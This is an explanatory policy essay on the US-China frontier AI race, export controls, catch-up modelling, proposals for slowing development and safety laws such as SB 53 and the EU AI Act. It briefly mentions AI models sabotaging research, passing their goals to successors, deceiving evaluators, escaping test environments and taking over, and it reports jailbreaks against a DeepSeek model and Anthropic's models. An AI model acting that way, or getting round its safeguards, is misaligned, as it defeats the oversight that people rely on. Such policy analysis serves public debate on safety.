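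Access to Mythos was still worth debating despite this kind of progress in open-weight models. Defenders had about six months to repair their systems, and by October the best closed models had advanced to 171. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such progress left little reason for the debate.

Chinese companies decide whether to publish their models, and their government allows them to do so. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former government adviser, was surprised that Beijing permits the release of such strong models, according to The Decoder. He attributed this mostly to officials failing to see the danger, and partly to a shortage of chips. A company without enough chips to serve many customers loses less by letting them run the model on their own machines. If he is right about the shortage, export controls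 have encouraged the releases that worry American officials most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models private.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from three months to more than a year. Raschka looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's benchmark score. Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) make similar comparisons with their own tests. The AI Futures Project, Dario Amodei and Donald Trump gave overall judgements. Amodei's is from his November essay, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Trump's is from remarks in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

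| Who | Estimated lead | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | 3 months | Best open-weight model and public closed models, on general benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, May | 4 months | The same groups, on its own index, averaged since January |
| AISI, 2026 | 4–7 months | The same groups, on cybersecurity |
| Epoch AI, October | 6–7 months | The same groups, on cybersecurity |
| AI Futures Project, summer | 4–8 months | American and Chinese capabilities overall |
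| Amodei, November | Rarely more than 6–12 months | American frontier developers and Chinese models |
| Trump, September | "At least a year, maybe a year and a half" | The two countries, with no stated method |

The first four rows compare open models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States because the best open models are Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private. Amodei's figure is closer to an upper limit than an average.

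The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly. Averages over many months, like Epoch AI's, avoid this problem.

Benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Scores on public tests can be inflated because developers prepare for them or because the questions end up in the training data. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks that the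 best closed models handled well.

The gap is also larger on long tasks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's tests, open models were about four months behind on short hacking exercises but seven months behind on long simulated attacks. A country that wanted to use AI for research or war would care more about the long tasks.

Comparisons of public models also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's long-run average gap of seven months. Nobody outside the companies can check the adjustment, but it explains much of the difference between Raschka's figure and Amodei's.

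Six to nine months is probably the best estimate of how far China is behind the frontier overall, including internal models. Trump could be right about a particular skill, but he offered no evidence and was explaining why he didn't want to share technology with China. The number of months can also be misleading when progress speeds up, because a developer six months behind in late 2026 has missed more progress than one six months behind in 2024.

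All these figures measure the lead, as defined at the start. Catch-up time is probably longer, because a follower would have less to copy if the leader stopped.

### Have export controls slowed Chinese developers?

In January 2026 the Trump administration was considering letting China buy chips one generation behind the latest, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). Amodei compared the idea to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. By November Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence.

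Chinese developers have found ways around US chip restrictions. Anthropic's paper cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was legal because the law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. In November the Commerce Department tightened its data-centre rules to address this gap.

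Even so, Chinese developers are short of chips. Executives at several of them say computing power is the main limit on their progress, and they blame US export controls. One executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". The executives have an interest in persuading Washington to sell, but the Chinese officials who say the controls are futile also have an interest in the policy. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the share should fall to 2% in 2027.

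Chinese AI companies are short of chips partly because they have less money to spend. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April, Kyle Chan said that export controls and limited capital together constrain these companies, particularly start-ups. Even without the controls, American companies would have far more chips because they can raise far more money.

Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence against the controls. A week before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were too short of compute to reach the frontier. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, then came close with K3. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that scarcity had forced the company to become efficient, and pointed to the training software it built because it lacked chips. But K3 was still behind the best American models, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index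 was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Moonshot's success shows that a small company can do a lot with limited compute, though it might have done better with more.

The controls have therefore probably cost Chinese developers some months, but nobody has isolated how many. Estimates of how much lead a compute advantage provides also vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years in late 2025, whereas IFP's conversion would give about 11 months.

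### Should the United States tighten the controls?

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped most chip smuggling, remote access and distillation. American models are 12–24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, those loopholes remain open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster across its economy and army, and sells cheap systems to much of the world.

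Anthropic's main argument in the paper is that governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for both, so Anthropic wants the party to get the strongest systems as late as possible. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip tests, and that China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States were well ahead.

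The promised lead looks optimistic. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. By IFP's conversion, that would give a lead of about 11 months, even with no distillation. A 24-month lead would need around 170 times China's compute. Anthropic expects the lead to compound as AI takes over more of the research, because a company with more chips could run more AI researchers. That could make up the difference, but it is a forecast about a process that has just begun.

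A larger American lead might not make the race safer. Models in which rivals cut safety work to get ahead suggest that a wide gap is dangerous when the rivals are very hostile. Anthropic assumes that China would respond to a large lead by negotiating, but China could also cut safety work, steal more technology or threaten Taiwan's chip factories.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls push China to build its own chips and hand a huge market to Huawei. He would prefer Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Nvidia would earn a lot from those sales, though that doesn't make him wrong. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still can't make enough. It also quotes the Chinese cloud executive, who thinks importing American chips would not slow China's own efforts. Huang's argument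 is stronger over ten years than over two, since China has caught up in other industries given enough time. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic does, has reason to give those later years less weight.

Advocates of open models object that restricting access also hurts ordinary users, who can run an open model privately, adapt it and keep using it even if its developer stops offering it. AISI accepts these benefits but calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", and wants governments to balance the two. Anthropic stresses the risk of misuse, citing tests by the US government's AI standards centre. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

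Chinese critics see the controls as an attempt to keep China behind. In September the *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook", as Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The newspaper also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, because countries would have to learn from their mistakes separately. The critics can point to Anthropic's commercial interest, since the policies it recommends would weaken its cheapest competitors.

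### What does the United States take from China?

Some American companies rely on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast and cheap. By March 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face more than a billion times, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. Between late 2023 and March 2026, about 70% of the new models that developers made by adapting existing ones started from Qwen, while the share based on Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to 10%.

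Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between hundreds of models, were Chinese open models. Closed models still earn most of the money. They took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter in mid-2025, before the strongest Chinese releases. Some American organisations refuse to use Chinese models because of legal rules or worries about their image.

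Research also flows from China to the United States. Because Chinese developers are short of chips, they have become good at training and running models with less compute, and American companies can adopt their methods from published papers. According to ChinaTalk, the United States still produces far more of the innovations that both countries use. But an American company with 16 times the compute of a Chinese competitor can apply a Chinese efficiency method to 16 times as many chips.

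## If the United States slowed down alone, what would happen to the global pace?

Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so an American slowdown would leave them with less to learn from. Some people, including Amodei, fear that China would take the lead, because its developers would keep working while American ones waited. Others predict that China would have to slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

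### How long would China take to catch up?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts both effects into one equation. It describes a follower that keeps going at full speed:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. Gan assumes the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. Fitting the equation to those figures gives a δ of 10.6%, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

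If the gap is 100 points when the leader halts, diffusion at first closes it by about 10.6 points a month and the follower's own research by about 2.4. Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. Alone, it would halve the gap about every 6.5 months, to 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and would never close it. The follower has to close the last part of the gap through its own research. That research speeds up as the follower gains chips and better models to help, so the follower catches up in 12 months instead of the 16 or so it would need if its research stayed at the initial speed.

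A follower that overtakes the leader has nobody left to copy, and in Gan's model it then advances at about 13% of the speed the leader would manage with the same capability on the same date. An American halt would therefore freeze the global frontier for a year and keep it slow for the rest of the halt. In one simulation, the leader pauses for three years while the follower continues. The follower passes it after a year, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because it restarts with three years' worth of new chips.

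Suppose instead that the United States only halves its speed. In a simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research never speeds up, China at first keeps its old pace and narrows the gap. As the gap shrinks, China has less to copy and slows down, until it too is moving at half its old speed. With the same starting figures, the lead settles at about 4.5 months and the catch-up time at about seven months. China slows down and the United States loses some of its lead, so both predictions are partly right.

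The United States would fall behind China only if it advanced more slowly than China does through its own research. In the full model, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.86% of its compute on improving capabilities, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader spends 0.5% on capabilities and a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months.

These results depend heavily on the follower's own research being weak. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. It would take less than six months because it would have more chips than the leader had when doing the same research. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research is much slower, only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow.

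The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, which would put China at about 6% of the American level. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so China's own research would run at about a quarter of the American speed. The closest case in the paper has a catch-up time of 9.1 months. If the 16-fold estimate is right, nine months is a better guess than 12, and China would also advance the frontier about twice as fast after overtaking the United States.

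### Which of these numbers are assumptions?

The figure of about a year comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group reasoned that China would need longer to catch up than its current lag of 4–8 months, because it relies so much on American work. The group thinks a year is enough to reduce the risk substantially. In its example, companies racing at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost all mental work. This period, the *takeoff*, carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government limits how much risk each company may take, the chance falls to about 40% and the United States stays ahead.

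Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The lead and the year are the group's own estimates, and the group offers the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% only as an illustration. Gan takes all five from the group, setting the lead at six months, so the paper doesn't independently support the year of room. The paper also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The 81%, the 10.6% and the 4.4 months are calculated from inputs like these, and small changes in the inputs can change them a lot. In the simpler version of the model, if catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress when the lead is four months and 58% when it is eight.

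### How could Washington slow American companies down?

The simplest rule is a temporary halt. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could do this now with almost no preparation. Progress would stop at once, but companies could stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run their models during the halt, so progress might be faster afterward than it was before.

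A more lasting option is to set minimum shares of each company's compute for customers and for safety research. The group suggests 70% and 25%, leaving 5% to improve capabilities. Inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve capabilities would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% while it worked out how much companies should publish. Most of the delay from these minimums comes early in the takeoff, when models are comparatively weak.

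The government could instead limit which models may do AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would hardly slow progress at first, because older models would be nearly as useful as new ones, but it would slow progress more once each generation was much better than the last. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little.

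The group prefers a rule that limits the risk each company creates, for example to below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk. A company could move quickly while it had strong evidence of safety but would have to slow down when it didn't, probably late in the takeoff. Unlike limits on compute, a risk ceiling also rewards a company for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design. But assessors would have to make judgements that companies could lobby to change and that a government could use against a company it disliked.

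Amodei's proposals of November 2026 combine several of these ideas. He wants a law that applies only to frontier developers and has five elements, which the Spanish-language news site Diario TI describes in detail:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
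- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

The first three would slow a company only if somebody found a problem. The waiting period applies every time but would probably gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker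 than the one being held back. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so the waiting period would have to be much longer, or another rule would have to provide most of the delay.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar objection to the 14 days. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. Six waits would then delay that AI by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them. Amodei describes the 14 days as a first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. It also reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, even a complete ban on using AI for this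 research would cut the company's pace by only about half.

The last element could slow companies far more, depending on where regulators set the thresholds. Amodei prefers it to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency choose the thresholds, but he doesn't suggest any himself. It resembles the checkpoints in his September essay. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that, under that plan, a model that reached a set capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance.

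Enforcement is also a problem. thezvi supports the principles but thinks a determined company could meet the risk-report requirement without becoming safer. The politics are also unsettled. Amodei now wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, but according to Diario TI, a draft Anthropic bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. It would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require safeguards before AI crosses each new threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The proposal relies on standards agreed among companies and gives the government no specific role, which would leave the antitrust problem in place.

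IFP would wait for more evidence before slowing anything. It proposes that the government first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Companies that crossed them would have incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers or making the research safer. Progress might still be much faster than today. IFP's caution has some basis, because in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's did. A conditional rule has little downside if the acceleration never comes, but if it does, regulators may have only weeks to agree that a company has crossed a threshold.

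### Could a domestic slowdown make the world less safe?

A rule can make American AI safer but put the world in more danger, because it also gives a less careful rival more time. Gan simulates several rules, assuming that the trailing country races throughout. In the simulations, each country's AI can cause a catastrophe, and the risk rises with its capability and speed and falls as the country's researchers learn more about safety.

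The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. In the third column, the first country to complete the takeoff makes both countries' AI safe, for example by using its own AI to defend against the other's. In the last column, the follower stays dangerous until it completes the takeoff itself.

| Rule in the leading country | When it slows progress | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the follower carries on |
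|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, research compute moved to safety | At the start | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month halt, all compute moved to customers | At the start | 71% | 96% |
| Minimum shares (70% customers, 25% safety) | Throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may do AI research | Mostly late | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Mostly late | 97% | 99% |

If the leader had no rival, its chance of causing a catastrophe would be 75%. The risk ceiling would cut that to 65%, and the limit on research models would cut it to 68%. With a follower racing, both rules raise the total chance of catastrophe because they slow the leader when models are already very capable. The follower nearly catches up, so the world has two dangerous programmes instead of one. Under the risk ceiling, the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13% to 47%.

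This result challenges the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. The group prefers this because it thinks going too fast is most dangerous then, and AI can contribute most to safety research. It concedes that spending more time at lower capability levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil models. It would also relax the risk ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling stays fixed. A flexible ceiling should do better than 97%, but it would protect the public less if China raced.

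The benefit of a halt is partly an assumption of the model. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a simplified one-year pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, a target borrowed from the AI Futures Project. With that setting, a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. If safety research is less productive, a halt achieves less. The table shows how much the benefit depends on safety research, since the two halts last equally long but the one that moves compute to customers prevents far fewer catastrophes.

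In the last column, where finishing first doesn't let the United States protect everyone, a US halt on its own lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Making the follower safer helps more. The risk after a halt falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower keeps its weaker programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. An American government that slowed down alone would therefore have a strong reason to publish its safety research for others, including China, to use.

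### Could the United States lose its lead?

The American lead may be smaller than six months, since the lowest recent estimate is three. In the simpler version of Gan's model, halving the gap from six months' progress to three cuts catch-up time only from 12 months to about eight, because copying would have closed the first half of the gap quickly anyway. thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei says, especially in the ability to push the frontier a long way instead of following it. That ability matters most if the United States stops for a long time, and China's compute indicates it better than benchmark scores do.

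The AI Futures Project assumes that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. US officials would first have to notice, which would be harder if Chinese companies kept their best models private. They would then need to lift the rule in time, which an agency could probably do faster than Congress.

A lead that shrinks during a slowdown can recover. In the simpler model, a six-month halt cuts the lead from six months of progress to about two, but the lead is above five months again a year after American companies return to full speed. However, the whole takeoff might last only 18 months, so a government that used up its lead early might have none left when models became most dangerous.

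Researchers disagree about when to use that margin. Everyone at the AI Futures Project would slow down sharply once AI can fully automate coding, but they disagree about whether to do so already. Its forecasters' median estimates for when AI will reach that point fall between 2027 and 2030. In Gan's main case, the takeoff would last 18 months, the best time for a halt is the very start, and the halt leaves the risk at 29%. If the takeoff would last 36 months, the best time is almost 15 months in, and the halt leaves the risk at 49%.

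Restarting also has dangers. In Gan's model, companies keep adding chips during a halt, so they progress faster afterwards. By its formula, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months takes only about 11 after a one-year halt, so the halt delays the end by about five months. After a three-year halt, the takeoff would last less than four months. A government could reduce this effect by restricting new data centres or making companies speed up gradually. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them.

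Some developers might move abroad to escape the rules. Researchers can move fairly easily, but a frontier developer also needs huge amounts of compute, and the US government controls the sale of American chips. New US rules on remote access led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia, according to Diario TI, so a country that wanted to host these developers could not count on getting chips. Small teams and individual researchers are therefore more likely to leave, and they could still take valuable knowledge with them. A company could more easily keep its headquarters in the United States and train in a foreign data centre. To prevent that, the rules would have to cover American companies wherever their chips were.

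China may not copy American restraint. The AI Futures Project hopes it would, because China also wants AI development to be safe, and thinks matching rules in the two countries could lead to an agreement. China has never had to respond to real American restraint. The *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan, but that plan kept export controls in place, and Trump had refused to slow down. China might also hold back if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

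The follower in Gan's model keeps racing whatever the leader does, so the year of room doesn't depend on China copying an American slowdown. But the model also assumes that China wouldn't race harder. Chinese companies could respond to an American halt by moving chips from serving customers to research, and their government could pay for more. The model leaves out this response, which is probably the one American officials fear most.

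### Could better security widen the lead?

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down could even leave the United States further ahead, because China could probably steal a superhuman AI from today's American companies. If the companies improved their security before building one, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

Gan's results support the part about security. If diffusion were half as fast, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch a halted leader instead of 12. A halt that used all the extra time would leave an 18% risk of catastrophe instead of 29%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for tighter chip controls, would extend catch-up time to 13.5 months and leave a 24% risk. The gains are modest because the follower relies mostly on copying at first and on its own research near the end. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would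 cost.

Halving diffusion would be difficult, because security doesn't stop knowledge from spreading through published papers, new hires and products. IFP recommends a wider set of measures, including government help against distillation, tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, and a government facility to test ways of protecting model weights. China might respond by spending more on its own research, which would offset some of the gain.

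Most of these measures would widen the lead whether or not American companies slowed down. The argument for slowing down is stronger if companies can't improve security properly while racing. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says its own delay helped it move staff to security. Outsiders can't tell how much of that work the company would have done anyway.

Gan's equation leaves out the theft of a model's weights, which would close the whole gap at once instead of a fraction of it each month. Slowing down limits what a thief could take in the meantime, because more advanced models would not have been built yet.

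## Do one country's AI safety rules spread to others?

A rule that holds back American developers also affects people in other countries who use their models, and it may change what other governments do. If California required a month of testing before anyone could sell a new model there, the result could be more testing abroad or less. A developer might delay the model everywhere, because selling two versions is more trouble than waiting. Or it might sell the model everywhere except California, and move its offices if the law applied to companies based there. Other governments might copy the requirement, or they might relax their own rules to attract companies that dislike California's.

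### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term *Brussels effect* for the European Union's ability to set standards for the rest of the world without negotiating them. Companies that sell in Europe have to follow its rules on matters such as chemicals and personal data, and often find it cheapest to follow them everywhere. Their home governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

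Bradford sets out five conditions for one country's rules to spread to others. The market must be too big for companies to give up. Its regulators must have the skill and legal powers to enforce their rules, and they must choose stricter rules than other places do. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as European shoppers, rather than to investors' money, which can move elsewhere. The product or conduct must also be *indivisible*, meaning that a separate version for each market would cost too much.

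Frontier AI is only partly indivisible. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so a rule about training would affect customers everywhere. But the developer can offer or withhold the finished model country by country. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-capable Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Documents spread most easily, because a safety policy that a company posts online for Californians can also be read in Brazil. Bradford's theory therefore suggests that disclosure rules should have effects worldwide, while companies can often confine the effects of a release rule to the jurisdiction that made it.

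### What do the rules of late 2026 require?

None of the main rules in the United States, the EU or China requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The most important American law is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it with other state laws and with the EU's rules. China's rules, by contrast, apply more to services offered to the public than to models, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express.

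| Rule | Is it binding? | Before and during training | At release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish summaries of risk assessments | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Developers may ask whether a model is covered | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model | No duties for developers |
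| EU AI Act | Yes | Tell the European Commission when a model will pass the compute threshold; assess and reduce risks | Provide technical documentation | Report serious incidents; keep the model secure |
| EU code of practice | No, but signing it helps a company show that it obeys the Act | Test the model at planned points in development | Use outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
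| China's Interim Measures | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Follow rules on training data, which regulators can inspect | Pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, in some cases | Police content, protect users and label AI output |

SB 53 applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. Their frameworks must cover *catastrophic risk*, the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds and may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from giving up its pause commitment in February 2026. The maximum fine per violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in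 the third quarter.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates a state office that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York considered that requirement but dropped it.

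The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than California's. Their strictest duties start at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and officials can add smaller models that they consider dangerous. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above California's threshold and about fifteen more were above only the EU's. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must also consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate.

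China also has guidance on frontier risks, but does not enforce it. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, by a national standards committee, names the dangers that worry American developers, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. The committee asks developers to check safety during training, but the framework gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe these checks. The Interim Measures are binding, but according to Zhao, a company that only publishes a model's weights may not be offering a service to the public. In that case, the measures might not cover the Chinese models that spread most widely.

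### Do companies publish safety frameworks because of these laws?

The main American developers each publish one safety framework for the whole world. This practice began before the EU and California had rules on it, so it is weaker evidence of the Brussels effect than it seems. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and 20 companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU code followed in July 2025 and California's SB 53 that September. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice.

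The laws may still explain why companies keep publishing their frameworks. California law now prohibits large developers from withdrawing their frameworks or lying about following them. People outside California benefit because they can read the same documents. They benefit less from California's rules on internal use of AI, because developers send their summaries of those risks to the state in confidence.

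CSIS doubts that Europe exported its approach, and argues that American and European rules developed together. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, and European negotiators used it as a benchmark. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use the number. Some of the same people also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported an earlier Californian bill, then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. Because the rules share so many influences, their similarity is poor evidence that one government copied another.

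The EU requirements that go beyond California's are a better test of the Brussels effect, because companies can't be following them to satisfy California. The evidence from these requirements is mixed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the full code in 2025, but xAI signed only its safety chapter and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal limits the code's influence more than the Act's.

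Copying is much easier to demonstrate between American states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said that the state's RAISE Act built on California's framework, according to Andrews of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, but Hochul cut it back towards the Californian version under pressure from the technology industry. Copying therefore weakened New York's law, but it also lets companies meet most of both states' requirements with one framework.

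Illinois could do more to improve safety elsewhere, because a developer would find it hard to have a model evaluated for only one state. If an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it, every user gets the safer model. The company could instead stop selling in Illinois, but it would lose access to a market of more than 12 million people to avoid what is probably a small expense.

This has little effect on Chinese developers. SB 53's definitions do not mention where a company is based, so Alibaba, whose revenue is far above the threshold, might fall under the law if it trained a large enough model. But only California's attorney general can sue, and collecting a fine from a company in China would be difficult. China's rules have even less effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models there.

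### Have governments weakened their rules to keep up?

The EU softened its AI law in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. American pressure was one likely reason. Vice-President JD Vance had warned European leaders in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry, and Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards businesses needed to comply were late. The amendments left the main safety duties of frontier developers in place, so they did little to help American companies build stronger models faster.

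The United Kingdom is a clearer case. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain still had no such law in late 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if companies agree.

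Fear of falling behind influenced American rules as well. Trump was due on 21 May 2026 to sign an order on reviewing new models, but postponed it because he thought it "gets in the way" when the United States was leading China. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while some companies wanted a limit of about 14. The final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government up to 30 days and says its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

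The administration had opposed almost any regulation of AI until Anthropic revealed Mythos in April. CSIS concludes that the model's hacking skills persuaded officials to consider reviewing models before release. Alarm over what a domestic model could do moved policy towards caution within two months, despite the race with China.

### How did Washington hold back models in 2026?

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the government used a different power to tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Officials feared that hostile users could *jailbreak* the models (get round their safeguards).

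Anthropic disagreed with the decision. It wrote that the jailbreak it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, so outsiders could not check whether the shutdown was justified.

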